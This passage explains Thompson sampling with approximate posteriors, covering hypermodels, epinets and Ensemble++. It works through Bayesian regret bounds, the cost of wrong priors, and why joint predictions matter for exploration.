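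The number of coordinates D in z limits how accurate the spread can be. In the one-arm example, the right spread requires the noise terms for different observations to be uncorrelated across z. Their correlation is the product cₛ·cₜ, which is zero only if the two vectors are perpendicular, and at most D vectors can all be perpendicular to one another. Random vectors get closer to perpendicular as D grows. If the prior also uses a random vector of length 1, the sampled variance is right on average over the random vectors, but after many rewards it is typically off by a fraction of about √(2/D), or about 50% for D = 8, 26% for D = 30 and 10% for D = 200. These figures assume that the noise does not influence the actions. If it does, the hypermodel has the same problem as an ensemble.

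The added noise does not always help. On a bandit problem whose rewards came from a neural network, Dwaracherla and colleagues obtained lower regret without it for both ensembles and linear hypermodels. They suggest that the randomness of gradient descent was already enough. When they doubled the standard deviation of the reward noise, adding noise during training helped.

When g is linear and the base model is also linear, every sampled prediction has a Gaussian distribution, so the hypermodel cannot represent a more complicated posterior. Dwaracherla and colleagues prove that if the base model is a neural network, a linear hypermodel can approximate arbitrarily closely any distribution over bounded reward functions on finitely many actions. In their construction, g copies z into some of the network's bias terms (the constants added inside each unit) and leaves all other weights fixed. The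 network's layers then transform z into the required rewards. A hypernetwork, in which g is itself a neural network, therefore cannot represent a wider range of distributions. But the proof relies on a sufficiently large base network with suitable weights, which gradient descent may not find.

A bigger obstacle is the size of B, which has D entries for every weight in the base model. A linear hypermodel therefore stores as many numbers as an ensemble of D + 1 networks, but it can produce unlimited different models instead of D + 1. Representing an arbitrary Gaussian distribution over the weights would need as many coordinates as there are weights, which would again make the size of B quadratic in the number of weights. Designers therefore restrict B, for example by letting each coordinate of z affect only some of the weights.

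### Epinets

An epinet leaves the weights of the large network alone and makes only a small added part depend on the index. Osband and colleagues define the combined prediction as

f(a, z) = b(a) + l(h(a), z) + p(a, z).

Here b is the base network, an ordinary network that does not take z as input. The list h(a) contains features that the base network computes, such as the outputs of its last hidden layer. The small network l is the learnable part of the epinet, and p is a prior function that training never changes. In the epinet experiments, l takes the features and z, produces one number for each coordinate of z, and returns the dot product of those numbers with z. Its output starts near zero, so at first almost all the variation between indices comes from p.

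A linear base network with a linear epinet is the same as a linear hypermodel. But in general, an epinet does not define a distribution over the base network's weights. For example, if the base network is a weighted sum of the inputs and the epinet adds a multiple of z, the result is a weighted sum plus a constant that no choice of base network weights could produce.

The epinet receives the features through a stop-gradient, which treats them as fixed numbers when computing weight updates. The error still changes the base network through the base network's output b(a), but not through the epinet. Osband and colleagues report that training then produces good models more reliably. An engineer can also freeze an existing network and train only the epinet. Osband and colleagues did this with ResNets, a family of image classifiers, using an index with 30 coordinates and a learnable part with one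 hidden layer of 50 units.

At each training step, the algorithm draws a batch of observations and a batch of indices, averages the loss over all the pairs and adjusts the weights. For labels such as click or no click, the loss can be the ordinary log loss, which scores one prediction at a time. It might seem that such a loss would remove the differences between indices, and on its own it would. For a squared loss, the average over z is

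average of (f(a, z) − y)² = (average of f(a, z) − y)² + variance of f(a, z),

so any disagreement between indices increases the loss. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use epinets in place of ensembles to learn from a fixed data set. They warn that, without further regularisation, such a loss can be at its minimum when every index gives the same estimate.

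The prior function counteracts this collapse. Each z has a different p(a, z), so the trained parts must learn a different correction for each index. Cancelling p where there are observations lowers the loss, and a penalty on large weights limits changes beyond that. Osband and colleagues found that results on small test problems were sensitive to both the size of the prior function and the strength of the penalty.

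Training can also give each index its own version of the data. Rewards can be perturbed by adding the noise σcₛ·z, as in a hypermodel. For labels, the loss can skip observation s whenever cₛ·z falls below a threshold, so that each index trains on a different subset. Osband and colleagues used neither method on their main classification problems, but they recommend randomly perturbing the data when the labels are noisier and the amount of noise varies between inputs.

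For the Gaussian linear model, a linear epinet trained with added noise and a random prior function provably approaches the exact posterior as the number of coordinates in z grows. The theorem assumes a fixed data set and noise independent of it, so it does not cover data collected partly by acting on the epinet's predictions.

*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* trains each long-run value prediction toward the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation, computed with the same index z as the prediction. If the predicted value of a later situation is high under one index, training therefore also raises that index's predictions for the actions that lead there, which a sampled model needs to produce a consistent plan.

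### Randomness in the last layer only

Two designs from 2024 use the index only in the final linear layer of a network. *Q-Star Meets Scalable Posterior Sampling* (2024) applies a linear hypermodel to that layer, and all indices share the features learned by the layers below. This keeps the number of parameters low, but it assumes that uncertainty about the last layer is enough, which the paper presents as a conjecture backed by experiments.

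The assumption can fail when the shared features lose information. If the hidden layers give two actions nearly the same features, every sampled model predicts nearly the same reward for both, even if one of them is untried. A prior function that takes the original input can still give the two actions different predictions. The epinet that Osband and colleagues attached to image classifiers included such a prior function, made up of 30 small networks that take the image as input.

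Ensemble++, the method of Li and colleagues, combines a last-layer hypermodel with the ensemble update. In the linear case, it keeps the exact posterior mean μ and a matrix A with M columns. It updates each column like an ensemble member, but fits it to noise alone instead of reward plus noise. To make a decision, the algorithm draws z from a distribution such as the standard Gaussian and uses the model μ + Az. An ordinary ensemble would choose one column, but Ensemble++ mixes them all. With eight columns, it can produce infinitely many models, though they vary in at most eight independent directions around μ.

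Li and colleagues prove that, with enough columns, the covariance of the sampled models stays between 0.5 and 1.5 times the correct covariance throughout the horizon, with high probability. Unlike the exact result for ensembles, theirs holds even when the random draws influence the actions.

The neural version uses learned features h(a) in place of the fixed ones:

f(a, z) = h(a)·(μ + ∑ₘ zₘ(θₘ + θ₀,ₘ)),

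where each θ₀,ₘ is a fixed random list that serves as the prior function. For every observation and every m, the loss asks for a prediction of y + wₘ when z has 1 in position m and zeros elsewhere, and of y − wₘ when that 1 becomes −1. When the two squared errors are added, the cross terms cancel, leaving twice

(y − h(a)·μ)² + (wₘ − h(a)·(θₘ + θ₀,ₘ))².

μ therefore learns to predict the reward, while each θₘ learns to predict noise. With many observations of similar actions, the noise averages out and the fitted values shrink towards zero, so the models agree. Without data, θ₀,ₘ keeps them apart. A stop-gradient prevents the noise from affecting the shared features. The covariance guarantee does not extend to this neural version.

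### Memory and computing cost

The table gives the number of values each construction stores for a small network when M or D is 8. The network has 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and one output, for a total of 10,689 weights. The epinet has the sizes that Osband and colleagues used on small test problems, with two hidden layers of 15 units in the learnable part and eight tiny prior networks. Its learnable part reads both the original input and the last hidden layer.

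| Construction | Trained values | Fixed values | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 separate networks with full-size prior functions | 85,512 | 85,512 | 8 |
| Linear hypermodel over all weights, with a linear prior | 96,201 | 85,512 | Unlimited |
| 8 final layers on shared features, with a separate prior network | 11,144 | 11,144 | 8 |
| Epinet | 13,652 | 4,328 | Unlimited |
| Ensemble++ | 11,201 | 512 | Unlimited |

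Sharing the hidden layers saves far more memory than any choice of index. Ensemble++ is the smallest here, and Li and colleagues criticise epinets for their extra parameters. The epinet adds about two-thirds to the number of stored values on this network, but its size doesn't have to grow with the base network. On the image classifiers, the base network and epinet together had fewer parameters than two copies of the base network. The largest ensemble that Osband and colleagues tested had 100 copies.

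Li and colleagues also left the epinet out of an experiment with the language model GPT-2, arguing that an epinet has to read the raw input, which is awkward for text. That is true of the version they used, but under the definition by Osband and colleagues, the learnable part can work from the base network's features alone, and so can a prior function.

The three methods differ much less in computation time per decision than in memory. After drawing m, an ensemble evaluates only that member and its prior function on the available actions, so a large ensemble is hardly slower at choosing actions than a small one. A linear hypermodel first computes μ + Bz, which on this network takes about as long as evaluating eight actions, and then uses the resulting weights for every action. An epinet runs the base network and the small networks once per action.

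Some other exploration methods need many models at once. Dwaracherla and colleagues drew 500 models per decision for information-directed sampling, which weighs expected regret against information gained. An ensemble would have to store and evaluate hundreds of networks to do this. With an epinet, the base network runs once per action, and only the small networks run again for each index.

Updates are where a large ensemble becomes expensive. If each member takes three gradient steps after every decision, an ensemble of 50 takes 150. For a hypermodel, Dwaracherla and colleagues estimate the cost of an update as

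gradient steps × indices per step × observations per batch × parameters used per index.

They compared ensembles with linear hypermodels on bandits with independent Gaussian arms, tuning each method to reach the same target regret with as little computation as possible. With many arms, the linear hypermodel needed 50 to 100 times less computation. It gave each arm its own coordinates of z and small set of parameters, so the reduction depends partly on knowing in advance that the arms were independent. An epinet's updates also take little computation, because each observation passes through the base network only once per gradient step, however many indices are in the batch, and not at all if the base network is frozen and its features are stored.

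In the Gaussian linear model, these approximations save little or no computation. Li and colleagues estimate that exact Thompson sampling takes on the order of d³ operations per decision for d coefficients, while Ensemble++ takes on the order of d²M with M columns. With as many columns as their proof requires, Ensemble++ takes slightly more computation. Its advantage is that the same kind of update also works for neural networks, where Li and colleagues keep the computation per decision constant by storing only the latest observations and fixing the number of gradient steps. Storing 10,000 observations was enough for good results over 100,000 decisions.

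## What is proved when the posterior is exact

With an exact posterior, Thompson sampling takes each action with the posterior probability that it is the best one. Russo and Van Roy used this fact to prove two general upper bounds on Bayesian regret. They proved one by comparing Thompson sampling with algorithms that act on optimistic estimates, and the other by measuring how much information each decision gives about which action is best.

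### The confidence-bound argument

An upper-confidence-bound algorithm scores each action by the highest average reward still plausible given the data, then takes the action with the highest score. An action can score highly because its results are good or because it has few trials, so the algorithm explores without randomness. By 2013, researchers had proved regret bounds for many such algorithms but very few for Thompson sampling on related actions. In *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, Russo and Van Roy showed how to carry the existing bounds over to Thompson sampling.

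Let r(a) be the true average reward of action a, and let U_t(a) be any score computed from the history before decision t. A* is the best action and A_t is the action that Thompson sampling takes. Once the history is known, U_t is just a fixed list of numbers. A_t and A* have the same distribution given the history, so their scores have the same average:

E[U_t(A_t)] = E[U_t(A*)].

Subtracting one side from the expected regret and adding the other gives

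E[r(A*) − r(A_t)] = E[U_t(A_t) − r(A_t)] + E[r(A*) − U_t(A*)].

The first term on the right is the amount by which the chosen action's score exceeds its true average. This excess shrinks as data accumulate. The second term is positive only if the score tends to underestimate the best action, which a sensible score rarely does. Summing over all T decisions gives the Bayesian regret.

The true averages r do not cancel as the scores do, because A* depends on r, while A_t depends only on the history and a random draw. A* is therefore more reliably an action with a high true average than A_t is, and the regret is the difference between the two actions' true averages.

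We can check this with the gambler from the first section, who picks arm 1 with probability 0.82 and arm 3 with probability 0.18. If the scores are the upper ends of the two arms' central 95% ranges, 0.63 and 0.78, the average score is 0.657 for both A_t and A*. The two terms are 0.0876 and −0.0402, which add up to an expected regret of 0.0474. Poorly chosen scores of 0.70 and 0.95 would change the terms to 0.1755 and −0.1281, but the sum would still be 0.0474.

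For an upper-confidence-bound algorithm, the corresponding split gives only an upper bound on regret, and it depends on the scores the algorithm uses to choose actions. Badly designed scores lead to bad choices. Thompson sampling doesn't use scores, so a proof can use whichever scores give the tightest bound.

For K arms with rewards between 0 and 1, Russo and Van Roy use the observed average plus √((2 + 6 ln T)/n) as the score, where n is the number of earlier pulls. Subtracting the same amount gives a lower limit. For each arm, the probability that the true average ever leaves this range is at most 1/T, so such failures add regret only in proportion to K. Otherwise, a pull costs at most the width of the range. Adding up the widths over N pulls of one arm gives about 4√((2 + 6 ln T)N). The total over all arms is largest when each has T/K pulls, which leads to

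Bayesian regret(T) ≤ 2K + 4√(KT(2 + 6 ln T)).

The bound holds for every prior and any relationship between the arms. For ten arms and 10,000 decisions, it is about 9,592, while the most any method could lose is 10,000. The bound's growth rate is more informative, because growth of roughly √T means that the average loss per decision must tend to zero.

The same method gives a bound of order d√T·ln T when the average reward is a weighted sum of d features, for any prior on coefficients of limited size. The bound does not depend on the number of actions, which can be infinite. If only s of the d coefficients are likely to be nonzero, the bound is of order √(sdT), ignoring logarithms. Thompson sampling can also be much easier to compute in such problems than the usual upper-confidence-bound algorithm. If linear constraints define the available actions, finding the best action under a sampled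 model is a linear program, while finding the action with the highest upper confidence bound is NP-hard.

No useful regret bound is possible without some restriction on the possible rewards. Suppose the actions are the numbers between 0 and 1, and one of them, chosen uniformly at random, pays 1 while the rest pay 0. No algorithm will ever find it, so the regret is T. For general families of reward functions, Russo and Van Roy therefore state their bound in terms of two measures of complexity. The Kolmogorov dimension describes how many functions are needed to approximate the whole family closely. The eluder dimension, which they introduced, describes how well the rewards of actions already tried determine the rewards of the others.

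The split also holds when the available actions change between decisions, so it covers recommendations that depend on the visitor. It also covers the case where an operator rules out risky actions, and regret is then measured against the best permitted action.

### The information ratio

*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* takes a different route, through the uncertainty about which action is best. If action a is best with probability pₐ, this uncertainty has the entropy

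Ent(A*) = −Σₐ pₐ ln pₐ.

The entropy is 0 when the best action is certain and ln K when K actions are equally likely to be best. The information from decision t, written I_t, is the amount by which its outcome should reduce this entropy on average. Russo and Van Roy define the information ratio as

Γ_t = (expected regret of decision t)² / I_t,

with both quantities calculated from the posterior at that time. A low ratio means that a decision can be costly only if it also teaches a lot.

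Suppose one of two machines always pays 1 and the other always pays 0, and each is equally likely to be the good one. Thompson sampling picks the wrong machine half the time, so its expected regret is 0.5. Either choice reveals which machine is good, which removes all the entropy, ln 2 or about 0.693. The information ratio is 0.25/0.693, or about 0.36.

A limit on the ratio leads to a limit on regret in three steps. If Γ is at least as large as every Γ_t, the definition gives

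expected regret of decision t ≤ √Γ · √I_t.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of T square roots is at most the square root of T times the sum of the numbers under them. The Bayesian regret is therefore at most √(ΓT·E[I₁ + … + I_T]). Finally, each decision lowers the expected entropy by its expected information. The entropy starts at Ent(A*) and cannot fall below zero, so the information from all the decisions together cannot exceed Ent(A*). The result is

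Bayesian regret(T) ≤ √(Γ · Ent(A*) · T).

For the two machines, this bound is 0.5√T. It is exact for one decision, but for 10,000 decisions it gives 50, which is far too high because Thompson sampling makes at most one mistake. The Cauchy–Schwarz step allows for the worst case, in which information arrives in equal small amounts over the whole horizon.

### Why the ratio has a limit

To bound the ratio for K arms, let Δ(a, b) be the change in the expected reward of arm a if the gambler learned that b was the best arm. Thompson sampling picks arm a with probability pₐ, independently of which arm really is best, so the expected regret of a decision is

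Σₐ pₐΔ(a, a).

The information depends on how different the outcomes of an arm would look if one arm or another were best. Let D(a, b) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of difference between distributions, between the outcomes of a that the gambler would predict on learning that b was best and those the gambler predicts now. Then

I_t = Σₐ Σ_b pₐp_b D(a, b).

If all rewards lie within a range of length 1, a result called Pinsker's inequality gives Δ(a, b)² ≤ D(a, b)/2. A large change in expected reward therefore requires a large change in the distribution of outcomes. Combining this with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

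(Σₐ pₐΔ(a, a))² ≤ K Σₐ pₐ²Δ(a, a)² ≤ K Σₐ Σ_b pₐp_bΔ(a, b)² ≤ (K/2) I_t.

The middle step only adds terms that cannot be negative. The ratio is therefore at most K/2, whether or not the arms are independent.

For linear rewards, the numbers √(pₐp_b)Δ(a, b) form a square matrix with a row and a column for each action. Its trace is the expected regret, and the information is at least twice the sum of its squared entries. The squared trace of a matrix of rank k is at most k times the sum of its squared entries. This matrix has rank at most d because each Δ(a, b) is the inner product of the d features of a and a change in the d expected coefficients. The squared expected regret is therefore at most d/2 times the information, so d/2 replaces the factor K/2.

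Under full feedback, the gambler learns after each decision what reward every action would have given, whichever one was chosen. D(a, b) is therefore the same for every a, and averaging the square roots in Pinsker's inequality lowers the upper bound to 1/2.

The table applies these limits to ten actions that are equally likely to be best, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a horizon of 10,000.

| What a decision teaches | Ratio at most | Bound on Bayesian regret |
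|---|---|---|
| The reward of one arm among ten | 5 | 339 |
| The reward of one action, linear in three features | 1.5 | 186 |
| The rewards of all ten actions | 0.5 | 107 |

Rewards do not need a fixed range. If their deviations from the expected value are no more extreme than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the three limits become 2Kσ², 2dσ² and 2σ². A reward between 0 and 1 satisfies this condition with σ = 1/2, which gives the original limits.

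### The case of ten arms

The bound of 339 is the square root of 5 × 2.303 × 10,000, where 2.303 is ln 10. It amounts to an average loss of 0.034 per decision. The confidence-bound argument gave 9,592 for the same problem, and its bound is uninformative before about 9,100 decisions because until then it exceeds the horizon. The information bound falls below the horizon after 12 decisions.

Prior knowledge lowers the bound further. If one arm has a 90% chance of being the best and the other nine share the remaining 10% equally, the entropy is 0.545 and the bound drops to 165. If the best arm is certain from the start, the bound is zero. The confidence-bound result is 9,592 in all three cases because it depends on the number of arms, not on beliefs about them.

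For ten arms, ln 10 is the highest possible entropy, so the bound of 339 holds for every prior. Russo and Van Roy also cite a lower bound: for any number of arms and any horizon, there is a prior under which every algorithm has a Bayesian regret of at least √(KT)/20, which is about 16 for ten arms and 10,000 decisions. In that case, the Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling under the least favourable prior is therefore between about 16 and 339.

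The gap between the two formulas grows slowly with the number of arms, because the entropy adds a factor of up to √(ln K). Bubeck and Liu removed this factor in 2013 with a bound of 14√(KT), which grows with K and T at the same rate as the lower limit. But the constant 14 makes their bound 4,427 in this example. The entropy bound is lower unless ln K exceeds 392, which would require far more arms than any real problem has.

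### Very large and infinite sets of actions

The limit K/2 is of little use for problems with many related actions, and a better bound has to be derived from the relations between them. Suppose the commuter from the first section crosses a grid of ten by ten blocks. Each of her 184,756 routes uses 20 of the grid's 220 stretches of road. Suppose also that the times are scaled so that the average time per stretch on a route varies within a range of length 1.

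If the proof treats each route as a separate arm, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret until about 1.1 million trips. If the proof instead uses the fact that travel times add up along a route, it has 220 unknown averages to account for rather than 184,756 arms, and the bound falls below the largest possible regret after about 1,330 trips.

The commuter learns even more if she records the time on every stretch instead of only the total. When the decision-maker chooses m items out of d, sees each chosen item's outcome, and receives their average as the reward, Russo and Van Roy lower the limit on the ratio to d/(2m²). For the commuter the limit is 0.275, and the bound becomes informative from the fourth trip. This version assumes that the times on different stretches are independent given the history, so it does not cover bad weather that slows many roads at once.

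A continuous range of actions poses a different problem, because the entropy of the best action is usually infinite. However, finding the exact best action is rarely necessary. Dong and Van Roy (2018) used this fact to obtain bounds for very large finite problems. Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2025) extended their method to infinite problems in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces*.

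The method divides the actions into cells so that, if the best action is in a cell, any other action in that cell loses at most ε. The regret bound is then

εT + √(Γ̃ · Ent(cell of A*) · T),

where Γ̃ limits a modified information ratio, which counts information about the cell alone. Smaller cells reduce the first term but increase the entropy in the second. Thompson sampling itself does not use the cells, so the proof can choose their size after the fact.

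The proof connects the cells with Thompson sampling by comparing it, at each decision, with an imaginary algorithm that uses only a few representative actions from each cell. The representatives must be chosen so that Thompson sampling's expected regret exceeds the imaginary algorithm's by at most ε, and so that the imaginary algorithm learns no more than Thompson sampling does about which cell contains the best action. A single action might meet only one of these requirements, but Gouverneur and colleagues prove that a random choice between two suitable actions can always meet both, even when the cell contains infinitely many actions. Dong and Van Roy's version of this step worked only for finite problems.

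For linear rewards between −1 and 1, with feature lists of length at most 1, the result is

Bayesian regret(T) ≤ 2d√(T ln(√2 + 4√T/d)).

With three features and 10,000 decisions, the bound is about 1,330 out of a possible 20,000. It grows as d√(T ln T), which improves on the d√T·ln T from the confidence-bound argument. Russo and Van Roy had already obtained a similar rate for infinite action sets, but for a variant of Thompson sampling that rounds the best action to a finite grid.

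Gouverneur and colleagues also give a bound for rewards that change gradually between neighbouring actions. It depends on the number of small regions needed to cover the action set instead of the number of actions. The bound assumes the limit Γ̃, which gradual change alone does not guarantee. For linear rewards, Dong and Van Roy's earlier work provides this limit.

### What Thompson sampling optimises

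Thompson sampling has no explicit objective, and these bounds don't show what it trades off at each decision. Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, answer this by studying the sum of squared expected regrets over an unlimited number of decisions. Each squared expected regret equals Γ_t·I_t, so the sum is at most Γ · Ent(A*), or about 11.5 for ten arms. On average, then, at most 1,151 decisions can have an expected regret of 0.1 or higher, however long Thompson sampling runs.

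For two arms with true averages r₁ and r₂, let v be the covariance between the difference r₁ − r₂ and its sign, which is +1 if arm 1 is better and −1 if arm 2 is. Qu and colleagues show that Thompson sampling sets its selection probabilities to minimise

(expected regret)² + v × (expected reward).

The first term alone would lead to greedy choice. The second term penalises a high immediate reward, which pushes the choice towards the arm that currently looks worse. Its weight v is zero when the better arm is known and grows with the reward at stake when the better arm is uncertain. Solving the minimisation gives an expected regret of exactly v/2. For the gambler's arms 1 and 3, v is 0.0948, so the regret is 0.0474, as found above.

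The policy that minimises the sum of squared regrets has the same form but a different weight, which takes future learning into account. Qu and colleagues compared it with Thompson sampling in 20,000 simulated runs with one uncertain arm, whose mean reward had a standard Gaussian prior, and another whose mean reward was known to be 0. Thompson sampling had the higher regret. At the start, both arms have an expected reward of 0, so trying the uncertain arm sacrifices no expected reward and is the only way to learn, but Thompson sampling picks it only half the time.

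### Guarantees for one fixed problem

Bayesian regret is an average over problems drawn from the prior, so it can be low even if regret is high on some of them. Since the regret on each problem cannot be negative, Markov's inequality implies that problems with more than ten times the average regret have at most a tenth of the prior probability. For example, if the Bayesian regret is at most 339, the chance of drawing a problem with regret above 3,393 is at most 10%.

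Stronger results exist for success-or-failure arms with uniform priors. The limit that Kaufmann and colleagues proved Thompson sampling attains is

regret(T) / ln T → Σₖ (θ* − θₖ)/KL(θₖ, θ*),

where the sum runs over the inferior arms and KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). The divergence KL(θₖ, θ*) measures how quickly results from arm k show that its success rate is not θ*. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that no algorithm with good long-run performance on every such problem can have a smaller limit.

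For the three arms with success rates 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the limit is 2.25 + 1.30, or about 3.55, so in the long run every tenfold increase in the horizon adds about eight lost successes. The 0.8 arm accounts for more of the loss than the 0.7 arm because distinguishing it from the best arm takes many more pulls.

This formula can be misleading at realistic horizons. If two arms have success rates of 0.500 and 0.499, always pulling the worse arm for 10,000 decisions gives a regret of only 10. The limit in this case is about 500, which suggests a regret of roughly 4,600. A later result by Agrawal and Goyal, also with uniform priors, avoids this problem by giving a bound of order √(KT ln T) that holds for all success rates at once.

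For linear rewards, Agrawal and Goyal analysed a version of Thompson sampling with a Gaussian prior and an extra parameter ε, between 0 and 1, that controls how quickly the posterior narrows. As Russo and Van Roy report it, the regret on any fixed problem is, with high probability, of order

(d²/ε)√(T^(1+ε)),

ignoring logarithms. This grows faster with both d and T than the Bayesian bound of order d√T·ln T. The proof cannot average over coefficients that the prior considers plausible, and has to cover the case in which the true coefficients are unusual.

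In a symmetric problem, the better rate also holds for each fixed coefficient vector. Russo and Van Roy consider coefficient vectors of known norm, with a uniform prior over directions and every feature vector of norm at most 1 available as an action. Rotating this problem leaves it unchanged, so ordinary Thompson sampling has the same regret for every direction. Its worst-case regret therefore equals its Bayesian regret, and the d√T·ln T bound applies without changing how the posterior narrows.

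### The conditions behind the bounds

The Bayesian analyses in the 2018 tutorial assume that the prior is correct, each model is an exact draw from the posterior, every decision uses a fresh draw, and the algorithm finds the best action under the sampled model. They also assume that rewards follow the stated model and that their distributions do not change over time.

A correct prior here means that nature chooses the problem at random from the same distribution that the algorithm starts with. Russo and Van Roy give a general limit on the cost of a different one. Suppose the problems really come from a distribution P, but the algorithm uses Q as its prior. Then

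regret on problems from P ≤ C × regret on problems from Q,

where C is the largest value of the ratio between the probability densities of P and Q. The right-hand side is an ordinary Bayesian regret with a correct prior, so the earlier bounds apply to it.

The limit works best for a short list of possible problems. If there are ten candidates and the algorithm treats them as equally likely, C is at most 10, whichever is true. With many unknown quantities, C quickly becomes too large to be useful. Suppose the success rates of ten arms come from independent Beta(2,2) distributions, but the algorithm assumes uniform ones. The density ratio is at most 1.5 for each arm, so it can reach 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, for all ten together. This raises the bound from 339 to more than 19,000, which exceeds the largest possible regret over 10,000 decisions.

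If the two distributions are swapped, C is infinite, because the Beta(2,2) density falls to zero at success rates of 0 and 1. But a Beta(2,2) prior differs from a uniform one by only one imaginary success and one imaginary failure per arm, which real data soon outweigh. Thompson sampling may therefore still do well when C is large or infinite, even though this inequality then gives no guarantee.

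Other wrong priors cause large losses. Suppose one arm is known to succeed half the time and a second arm succeeds with probability 0.6. If the prior rules out rates above 0.4 for the second arm, Thompson sampling never tries that arm and loses 0.1 successes per decision on average.

A prior can do nearly as much damage without ruling anything out. Suppose the second arm's prior is Beta(10,40), as if it had already succeeded in 9 of 48 trials. A draw from this prior exceeds 0.5 about once in 216,000 decisions, and the posterior does not change until the gambler tries the arm. The gambler therefore has a 95% chance of never trying it in 10,000 decisions, which would lose about 1,000 successes. With a uniform prior, the gambler would have a 50% chance of trying the second arm at the first decision. The density ratio is large when the algorithm's prior gives too little probability to problems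 that occur, so a prior that is too broad is usually safer than one that is too confident.

The other conditions matter because both proofs require A_t and A* to have the same distribution given the history. An inexact posterior directly breaks this match, and the size of the resulting loss depends on which part of the distribution is wrong.

Delayed updates do less harm. If a website updates its posterior once every B visitors, A_t still has the distribution that A* had at the last update, so the confidence-bound split holds with scores from that time. For K arms, the delay adds regret of order KB but doesn't change how the bound grows with T. The same is true if the website uses one draw for each block of B visitors, but not if it reuses a small set of models indefinitely, as an ensemble does.

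Approximate optimisation also adds limited regret if the error is small. Suppose the search always returns an action within ε of the best under the sampled model. Applying the same search to the true model would give an action A′ within ε of A*. Given the history, A′ has the same distribution as the action the algorithm takes, so both proofs work with A′ in place of A*. The additional regret is at most εT. With ten arms, an error of 0.01 per decision would raise the bound from 339 to 439.

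## What an approximate sampler must get right

Exact Thompson sampling takes each action with the posterior probability that it is the best one. An approximate sampler departs from these probabilities, and how much reward it loses as a result depends on the kind of error. It can explore badly even if it predicts each individual reward perfectly, but it can also overestimate its uncertainty about every action several times over and lose only a moderate amount of reward.

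### A bandit with one unknown action

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) describes a bandit problem with K actions. The agent knows that every action except the last pays 1 with probability one half and 0 otherwise. The last action either always pays 0 or always pays 1, and the agent considers both equally likely. The best plan is to try the last action once and keep choosing it only if it pays 1.

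A marginal prediction gives the probabilities for one outcome. Here, every action has the same marginal prediction, which gives an outcome of 1 a probability of one half. A joint prediction gives the probabilities for several outcomes together, and two outcomes are enough to show the difference.

| Two outcomes of the same action | 1, then 1 | 1, then 0 | 0, then 1 | 0, then 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
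| Any of the other actions | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| The last action | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Suppose there are 100 actions. Until exact Thompson sampling has tried the last action, it draws a success rate of 0 or 1 for that action, with equal probability, and 0.5 for all the others. It therefore chooses the last action with probability one half at each decision. If that action always gives a reward of 1, Thompson sampling makes one other choice on average before trying it, which loses 0.5. If it always gives a reward of 0, the single try loses 0.5. The Bayesian regret is therefore 0.5, and it would be the same with a million actions.

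An agent with only marginal predictions cannot distinguish the last action from the others. If it picks at random, it makes 99 other choices on average before trying the last action. These choices lose an average of 49.5 in total if the last action's reward is 1. If its reward is 0, trying it loses 0.5. The Bayesian regret is therefore 25, fifty times that of exact Thompson sampling. With K actions, random picking has a Bayesian regret of K/4.

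The figure of 25 assumes that the agent corrects its prediction after trying the last action. An agent that stores only its current marginal predictions could not make this correction. A reward of 1 should raise the prediction for the last action from one half to 1 but leave the prediction for any other action at one half, and the stored numbers do not distinguish the two cases. Wen and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that updates using only its current parameters and the latest observation must retain nearly all the information in the data about joint outcomes to keep its marginal predictions accurate.

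Tests of trained networks often miss this kind of error because they score one prediction at a time. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) found that methods with about equally good marginal predictions showed clear differences in their joint predictions.

### From joint predictions to regret

Wen and colleagues also prove that sufficiently accurate joint predictions make good exploration possible. Their theorem covers a variant of Thompson sampling for success-or-failure rewards. The variant makes each decision in three steps.

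1. The agent generates τ imaginary rounds, each with one outcome for every action.
2. It draws a list of success rates from the prior, updated on the imaginary rounds as if they were data.
3. It takes the action with the highest rate on that list.

The variant uses the real data only in the predictions that generate the imaginary rounds. If those predictions are exact, the variant approaches exact Thompson sampling as τ tends to infinity.

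The theorem requires a limit ε on the prediction error at every decision. The error is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact joint prediction of τ rounds to the agent's prediction. The prior can be anything, including one that links the actions. The result is

Bayesian regret(T) ≤ √(½KT ln K) + (K/√(2τ) + √(2ε)) · T.

The square root before the bracket is the information bound for exact Thompson sampling, which was 339 for ten actions and 10,000 decisions. The term K/√(2τ) appears because a finite number of imaginary rounds does not determine the success rates. The term √(2ε) comes from Pinsker's inequality and limits the loss from taking actions with the wrong probabilities.

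These conditions are demanding. In the ten-action problem, limiting the regret added by each source of error to 100 requires τ = 500,000 and ε = 0.00005. With 50 imaginary rounds or fewer, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret. The theorem therefore gives no useful bound for predictions of two outcomes, although two outcomes are enough to identify the unusual action in the example.

Step 2 also relies on the prior, which is often hard to compute with. In the example, the prior would even make up for missing joint predictions, because the last action's rate can only be 0 or 1 under it, so one imaginary success implies a rate of 1. Wen and colleagues suggest using the average of the imaginary outcomes instead, and conjecture that a similar bound holds.

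### Generating outcomes with a sequence model

Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, build a practical method on the same idea. They train a sequence model, the type of network behind language models, to predict an action's next outcome from its earlier ones. At each decision, the model generates the unseen outcomes one at a time, using each as data to predict the next. The agent then takes the action with the best completed record.

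The sampler must feed each generated outcome back into the model before generating the next. For the unknown action in the example, the first generated outcome is 0 or 1 and all later ones repeat it, so their average is 0 or 1. If the model generated each outcome independently, the average would be close to one half, as it is for every other action.

The number of generated outcomes also matters. With 100 actions and random tie-breaking, an agent that averages two outcomes per action tries the unknown action in only 2% of early decisions, because about 25 of the other actions also average 1. An agent that averages ten outcomes per action tries it in 48%, close to the 50% of exact Thompson sampling.

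Some earlier methods generated only one outcome per action. Suppose the agent has learned that the unknown action always pays 1. At each decision, about half of the other 99 actions also get a generated outcome of 1, so with ties broken at random, the agent picks the best action only 2% of the time. It keeps losing an average of 0.49 per decision, even though it already has all the data it needs.

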